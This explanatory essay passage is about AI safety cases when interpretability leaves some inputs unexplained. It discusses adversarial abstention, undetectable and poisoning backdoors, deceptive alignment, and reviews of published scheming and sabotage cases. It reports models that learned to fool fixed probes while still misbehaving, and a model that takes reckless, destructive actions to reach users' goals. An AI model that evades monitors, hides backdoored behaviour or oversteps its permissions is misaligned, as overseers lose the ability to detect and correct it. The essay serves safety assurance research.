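A developer might respond to attacks by sending more inputs to a fallback. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) defines a classifier's nominal error as the share of ordinary inputs that it gets wrong or abstains on, and its adversarial error as the share of manipulated inputs that it answers wrongly. The paper proves that expanding the region where the classifier abstains raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, however the designer chose the region.

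Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 of 1,000 ordinary inputs and 200 of 1,000 manipulated inputs. The designer makes it abstain on a region that contains 50 ordinary inputs it had classified correctly and 120 manipulated inputs it had misclassified. If abstentions count as errors on ordinary inputs but not on manipulated ones, the nominal error rises from 2% to 7% and the adversarial error falls from 20% to 8%.

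The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because abstentions count as errors for ordinary inputs but not for manipulated ones. It also applies only when one region contains the other, so a designer could still lower both errors by moving the region. Without a fallback, leaving more inputs unexplained reduces coverage without making the network more robust.

### Adjusting abstention during an attack

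Another option is to change the threshold for abstaining as results come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system in which a language model either answers each question or replies "I don't know". An attacker chooses each question after seeing all the earlier decisions. If the system answers, it receives simple feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, and uses it to adjust the probability of choosing each threshold.

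The theorem limits how far the share of answers that receive negative feedback can exceed its target. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. For a system that answers every question, with 1,000 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, we calculate that the excess is at most 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions and 1.3 points after a million. If the system answers only half of the 30,000 questions, the limit almost doubles, to about 14 points, because the mistakes are averaged over fewer answers.

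In one experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions from an attacker that was also a language model, and the target error rate was 20%. The attacker started with difficult questions, but these made the system abstain more often. It then mixed questions that made the system overconfident with easy ones on which the system was underconfident, but the error rate still stayed below the target.

The guarantee holds only on average over the whole series. In another test, with a target error rate of 10%, Lee and colleagues mixed questions from two datasets. The error rate was about 5–7% on the easier dataset and 16–21% on the harder one, so the overall rate mostly exceeded the target when most questions came from the harder dataset. An attacker could therefore cause harm in a small group of inputs without raising the average much.

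The guarantee also depends on accurate feedback. A user who doesn't notice a security flaw will give sabotaged code a thumbs up, and the method will count it as a correct answer. Abstaining never counts as a violation, so the theorem protects a system only if abstention prevents the network from acting. An attacker may be able to evade a detector that reads the network's internal activations, so a developer can't assume that a sorter tested on ordinary prompts will catch hostile ones.

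### Training can leave misbehaviour where nobody looks

The gaps in an explanation can become more dangerous even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, of which 90 misbehave on explained inputs and 10 misbehave only on unexplained inputs. The developer uses an explanation of each model to find and discard the 90. The share of dangerous models falls from 10% to 1.1% (10 of 910), but all 10 that remain misbehave only on unexplained inputs.

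The developer could instead retrain the 90 models until their explanations look harmless. If this fixes 60 but teaches the other 30 to misbehave only on unexplained inputs, all 1,000 models pass and 40 of them are dangerous. A passing model then has a 4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.1% when the developer discarded the failures. The explanations are as accurate as before, but passing is weaker evidence of safety because the failing models were trained to pass.

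Nobody has shown that training against explanations has this effect. The nearest evidence concerns probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property such as dishonesty from a network's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that used probes to train language models to be less harmful or more honest. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon learned to produce activations that the probes classified as harmless, but kept misbehaving. Behaviour improved substantially when the researchers kept updating the probes during training, and new probes trained afterwards could still detect the property about as well as before.

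The improved models sometimes behaved unexpectedly. One rarely refused harmful requests and often treated them as harmless instead. When asked how to make a bomb, it took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that the outcome depends on how researchers use the probes. The original probes still worked after training that compared pairs of answers, but not after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Retrained probes regained high accuracy in both cases. The researchers could not tell whether the successful method had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic outputs.

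These results suggest that a developer who corrects a model using an explanation should then build a new explanation and measure its coverage. This may not be enough for unexplained inputs. Researchers can update a probe for harmfulness because they have labelled examples of harmful answers, but a developer has no examples of undiscovered behaviour. Tests on the unexplained inputs also have to use the final model, since results for an earlier version may no longer apply. The developer could keep some of these tests out of training so that the model isn't optimised to pass them.

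### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography research shows how well someone can deliberately hide behaviour in a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. Testing the classifier on a random sample of applications does not reveal the backdoor, because the altered applications are extremely rare in ordinary data.

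"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of undetectability under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, a company that trains a classifier of any kind can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the outputs will reveal, because without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Second, for certain simple networks that use random features, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. In that case, the company follows the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

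The result for simple networks limits what any explanation could achieve. An interpretability method that reliably exposed such a backdoor in a reasonable time would also efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from the clean one, which the theorem rules out. The proof does not cover language models, and it doesn't show that backdoors in practice are this well hidden.

Since the bank cannot detect the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to neutralise it. The bank could require proof that the company trained the model correctly, using properly random numbers, though this would take much more computation. It could also add random noise to each application, which can disrupt the backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. A little more training may not help, because some of these backdoors survive it.

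### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender has a better chance if they only need to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the normal one on at most a share ε of inputs.
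4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, their lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to d × ε, where d is again the VC dimension, up to the 50% they would get by guessing. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, the chance of losing is about 1 in 10,000 times a constant. The defender's strategy is to learn a new function from the given function's answers on random inputs. Those inputs rarely include the trigger, so the new function will usually give the normal answer on it, and the backdoor is revealed when the two functions disagree.

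With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of functions that is efficient to learn. But neural networks can in principle perform very complicated computations, and Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size. The attacker can scramble the altered circuit so that an efficient defender can't detect its special treatment of the trigger, even when given both the entire circuit and the trigger.

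For some classes of function, the defender can detect backdoors well by examining the mechanism. In a decision tree, a path with 30 yes-or-no questions applies to only about one random input in a billion, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long path. If the tree has 1,000 branches, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a path that long. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag it if it reaches such a path.

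Looking for unusual activity does not always work. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, each possible combination of values at each step occurs at least one eighth of the time, so no individual step looks unusual on the trigger input. A defender could see the backdoor by first simplifying the formula. This is a problem for anomaly detectors that check parts of a network separately, and it suggests that the form of an explanation can matter as much as its accuracy.

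### Planted backdoors and ordinary training

These impossibility results assume that an attacker builds the function directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a network can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the attacker's training. An attacker therefore can't use those examples to teach the network a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

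Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For three published types of backdoor, the poisoned models averaged 79–90% accuracy at recognising triggers, and the defenders' models averaged 80–88%. With a deliberately hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance on new inputs, although the poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples.

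The defender in this theorem already has representative examples of the trigger, but the developer of a coding model may not know that a trigger exists. Kaneko also notes that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. For such backdoors, the main obstacle is finding the first examples, which may well be among the unexplained inputs.

Ordinary training might hide misbehaviour in a similar way, but this is a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because the attacker in their game has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would arise from its architecture and training data. A defence that learns a new function might therefore fail against a deceptive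 model, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

Other differences favour the developer. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling their proof uses, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. The developer can also examine the whole training process, which could be enough to reveal a trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, a defender who knew the secret key the attacker used to build the altered circuit could easily recognise the trigger.

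Experiments with planted behaviour have not settled the question. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models trained to have particular quirks. The techniques had limited success overall, and how easily they detected a quirk depended strongly on the training method and data, even when the models displayed the quirk equally often. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviour will also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

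An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can learn to ignore or suppress particular concepts, even when the activations contain them. If a developer relies on such an oracle, some inputs may count as explained even though the explanation leaves out the concept that makes them dangerous. To check for this, researchers need test cases where they already know what the activations contain.

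## What a safety case should say about unexplained inputs

Safety engineers rarely have a complete argument, so they have developed ways to record what is missing and decide whether it matters. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method in which the developer searches for doubts about the safety case and documents the search in it. A doubt that would undermine a step in the argument is called a defeater. If a developer claims that a model is safe because they understand it, the inputs their explanation leaves out are a defeater of that claim.

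### Doubts that undermine an argument

An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not justify the claim, such as too few tests, even though the claim may be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If an explanation of a coding model covers 95% of prompts, the other 5% are an undercutting defeater, because the explanation does not show whether the model sabotages code on them. A sabotaged program among the outputs for those prompts would be a rebutting defeater.

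Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of an argument to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one by one is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete, and the developer needs evidence for that too. To extend a claim from explained inputs to all inputs, the developer would need a side claim that the model will receive no unexplained inputs, which is false at 95% coverage. The developer can repair the argument by adding a separate claim about the unexplained inputs, with its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the step with "something missing here" until the developer has that evidence, so that nobody forgets the gap.

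They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to measure this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim has a negative score.

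We can apply this to an interpretability audit of the coding model. Suppose a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing the audit, and a model that sabotages code on explained prompts has a 10% chance. If all dangerous models were of this kind, a pass would score 0.8. But a model that sabotages code only on unexplained prompts would pass as often as a harmless one. If half of all dangerous models were like this, a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of passing, and the score would fall to 0.29. If all of them were like this, the score would be 0, however thorough the audit was on explained prompts. Nobody knows the proportion, and training a model until its explanation looks harmless could raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers.

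A safety case meets the standard of indefeasibility if the developer has dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain, and the developer must examine them and make a conscious decision about them. A case can therefore meet this standard even if 5% of inputs are unexplained, but not if the developer ignores those inputs.

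### Which gaps matter to the decision

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who decides whether to deploy a system should keep a register of what they don't understand. For each entry, they assess how well they grasp the item (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on grasping it.

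If the decision does not depend on what is unexplained, the gap is "felicitous ignorance", and the safety case only needs to record it. For example, a manager who needs only the result of an evaluation may not know how it works. If the decision does depend on what is unexplained, the gap is a self-defeater, and the manager has to close it, give good reasons for trusting someone else who understands the item, or not make the decision.

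Barrett and colleagues designed this register for gaps in a person's understanding of a safety case. We can also use it for gaps in an explanation of a network, where each entry would be a group of unexplained inputs. Suppose the coding model's explanation does not cover prompts in an old programming language, and software outside the network refuses them all. Nobody understands what the network would compute on those prompts, but the decision doesn't depend on it because the network's output never takes effect. If the explanation also leaves out prompts that let the model change a company's servers, and the model acts on them, that second gap is a self-defeater.

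All of a model's dangerous behaviour could occur in a group that makes up a small share of inputs, so a developer can't call a gap harmless just because the unexplained inputs are rare or have caused no trouble so far. The decision is independent of the gap only if something other than the explanation limits the harm, such as a refusal, restricted permissions or tests on that group.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case can be coherent only because its developers left out awkward facts. One of their questions for reviewers is "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" Reviewers can ask the same about the boundary between explained and unexplained inputs, since a developer can draw it to make the case look stronger. Another question is whether the developers acknowledge a doubt in one place but ignore it in the overall conclusion. A developer would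 be doing this if they mentioned the 95% coverage in an appendix and then concluded that the model is safe on every input.

### Five answers

A developer can respond to unexplained inputs in at least five ways:

| Answer | Claim | Evidence it needs | Defeater it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the use | The network acts only on explained inputs and is safe on them | Tests of the sorter and the refusal software, and evidence of safety on explained inputs | The sorter may miss some unexplained inputs |
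| Test the rest | Harm on unexplained inputs is rare enough to stay within the harm budget | Enough harmless trials on a random sample of unexplained inputs | Users may send different inputs later, and some harm may be too rare to find |
| Find independent evidence | Something other than the explanation keeps the system safe on unexplained inputs | Proof that other safeguards work on those inputs | One unusual input may defeat several safeguards |
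| Accept the doubt | The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of the possible harm, and reasons for accepting it | The estimate may be too low |
| Do not deploy | The evidence does not justify this use | A record of what is missing | People inside the company may still use the model |

A developer can legitimately narrow a safety case by limiting the system's use, because this restricts what the system does as well as what the developer claims about it. Barrett and colleagues found that this alone may not be enough. They tested their method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. They could not make a convincing case for general use, so they limited the agent to product development. They then widened the system they were assessing to include checks on the code, safeguards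 in the robots, and ways to withdraw harmful code. They had no evidence yet that these controls would work, so they had RobotCorp decide only whether to keep investing in the controls and leave the decision about deployment for later.

Testing requires a reliable way to judge the outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a judging method that engineers validated on an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation doesn't show how well the method judges outputs against the new requirements. The developer of a coding model could have the same problem with an automated reviewer that was good at finding sabotage in an earlier model's code, because the new model may write different kinds of programs, particularly in response to unexplained prompts.

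Independent evidence can come from the design of the whole system. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) discusses a system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks, one that turns a scan into a map of the tissue and another that uses the map to make a diagnosis. Nobody has explained either network, but doctors get a map for every scan and can compare it with the diagnosis. They understand how the system is organised without dividing the scans into explained and unexplained. The map would not reveal every error, and Ward and Habli warn that approximate explanations may not be accurate in all cases.

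If the developer accepts the doubt, they should record enough for someone else to challenge the decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends noting the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how serious the defeater could be. For the coding model, the main assumption might be that only employees can send prompts. If the company later opens the model to the public, the developer has to reconsider the doubt. A numerical confidence score can't replace this record because developers can manipulate such scores to look rigorous.

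Not deploying the model is the right answer if a self-defeater remains and none of the other answers works. That decision doesn't have to be permanent. RobotCorp's team had a list of missing evidence that would let the company reconsider.

### A short case for a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants its programmers to use a coding assistant for three months. The assistant can suggest code but cannot run it or change servers. A sorter marks each request as explained or unexplained. The safety case uses these labels, so a request wrongly marked as explained counts under Claim 1. The company's harm budget is one sabotaged program per 10,000 requests.

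The top claim is that, for the next three months, this version of the assistant will write sabotaged code in response to at most 1 in 10,000 of the programmers' requests.

- Claim 1: On explained requests, the rate is at most 1 in 20,000.
  - Claim 1a: The behaviour that the explanation predicts is harmless. Evidence: security engineers have reviewed it.
  - Claim 1b: The network departs from this behaviour on at most 1 in 20,000 explained requests. Evidence: something missing here.
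- Claim 2: On unexplained requests, the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Evidence: reviewers found no sabotage in the outputs for 3,750 randomly chosen unexplained requests. When the company planted sabotage in other programs, the reviewers caught 80% of it.
- Claim 3: At most 5% of requests are unexplained. Evidence: the company counts them every day and will suspend the assistant if the share rises above 5%.
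- Claim 4: The test requests are representative of those in use. Evidence: they are a random sample of what the same programmers asked last month.
- Claim 5: The programmers use the version that the company tested. Evidence: software compares the two sets of weights before the assistant starts.

If all of these claims are true, the sabotage rate is at most 0.95 ÷ 20,000 + 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or 0.975 in 10,000, which is just within the budget. Claim 2 needs 3,750 trials instead of about 3,000 because the reviewers miss a fifth of the sabotage.

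The company must also consider how likely it is that all the claims are true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to almost 5%. They expected that level of confidence to be very hard to achieve.

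The coding assistant's case depends on six claims that need their own evidence (1a, 1b, 2, 3, 4 and 5). If the company is 95% confident in each, the total doubt could be as high as 30%. To reduce it to 5%, the company needs about 99.2% confidence in each claim. Claim 2 would then need about 6,000 harmless trials instead of 3,750.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much they weaken the argument, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve. The most serious defeater here is the missing evidence for Claim 1b, which neither interchange interventions nor the existing proofs for small image classifiers can supply.

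The company therefore can't deploy the assistant on the basis of this case. It could instead treat every request as unexplained and test them all together. With the same reviewers and 95% confidence, this would take about 37,400 harmless trials, ten times as many as Claim 2 needs at that confidence level. The company could still use the explanation to choose what to test, but the explanation would no longer reduce the number of trials. Alternatively, the company could require a programmer to check every suggestion, if it can show that this catches enough sabotage.

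### What developers report now

Published safety cases for the most advanced models have similar gaps between evidence and claims. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claims that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that the model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests show it does not have both.

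*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six people. The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities being tested in real use.

They also challenged the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 an error in new code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the estimated losses from the CrowdStrike update were above it.

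DeepMind listed several defeaters itself and said that the case would still hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. They conclude that nobody can accept the residual risk while these defeaters are unresolved. By the same standard, a developer who reports that 5% of inputs are unexplained must also estimate how much harm those inputs could cause.

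The reviewers assessed the case as if it supported a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They say the case's shortcomings reflect the state of the field. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and being unusually open about some of its weaknesses.

One of their objections is that the tests measure behaviour, while the claim is about whether the model has certain internal abilities. Interpretability could help fill this gap, and Anthropic already uses it as evidence. Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed, makes four general claims. For one of them, Anthropic relied on an assessment that combined interpretability with simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. Anthropic describes the interpretability work as "exploratory".

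Even a detailed investigation can cover only part of a model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods for inspecting Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of one snapshot of the model from post-training. Some of the autoencoder's features were related to manipulation, bypassing security and avoiding suspicion. A developer who finds no such features active in a set of tests should say which layer, model version and inputs they examined.

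Interpretability can be more convincing when it reveals a problem than when it is used to rule one out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. A few well-studied examples can show that this happens even if most inputs are unexplained, but a developer needs evidence about all the inputs to show that something never happens.

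Developers also have to revise their view of residual risk when they learn something new. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.

### How much partial understanding should count

Barez and colleagues describe a disagreement among interpretability researchers about how much understanding safety requires. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and its supporters argue that genuine safety depends on having one. Barez and colleagues consider this approach the most suitable for guaranteeing in the long term that a model has no harmful behaviour. So far, its results come mainly from small models in controlled settings.

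Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever researchers understand now to improve safety. Some people argue that complete understanding may be impossible, and that waiting for it would delay useful products and what developers could learn from them. They think partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services. Barez and colleagues generally support deployment based on well-defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses.

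Under either approach, a safety case should claim no more than the evidence shows. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state what share of the model's behaviours, features or computations they examined, and limit their claim to that part. A safety case should also state what share of the inputs is explained.

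Researchers can also be wrong about inputs they thought they had explained. Barez and colleagues describe one team's explanation of how small networks learn a type of algebra problem. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. A safety case that depends on an explanation should therefore include a plan for revising it.

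Barez and colleagues recommend treating interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) likewise say in the *International AI Safety Report* that all current AI safeguards are flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection. But a prompt unusual enough to be unexplained may also be missing from the developer's tests and from a monitor's training data. Before counting the tests and the monitor as separate layers, the developer should test the monitor specifically on unexplained inputs.

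Feakins and colleagues object more basically that many AI safety cases treat a finished model as safe because its developers could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because test planes did not crash. An interpretability audit of a finished model has the same weakness if the developer reports only that the audit found nothing dangerous. Developers can avoid this by using interpretability during development, for example to decide which permissions to give a model or how to change its training.
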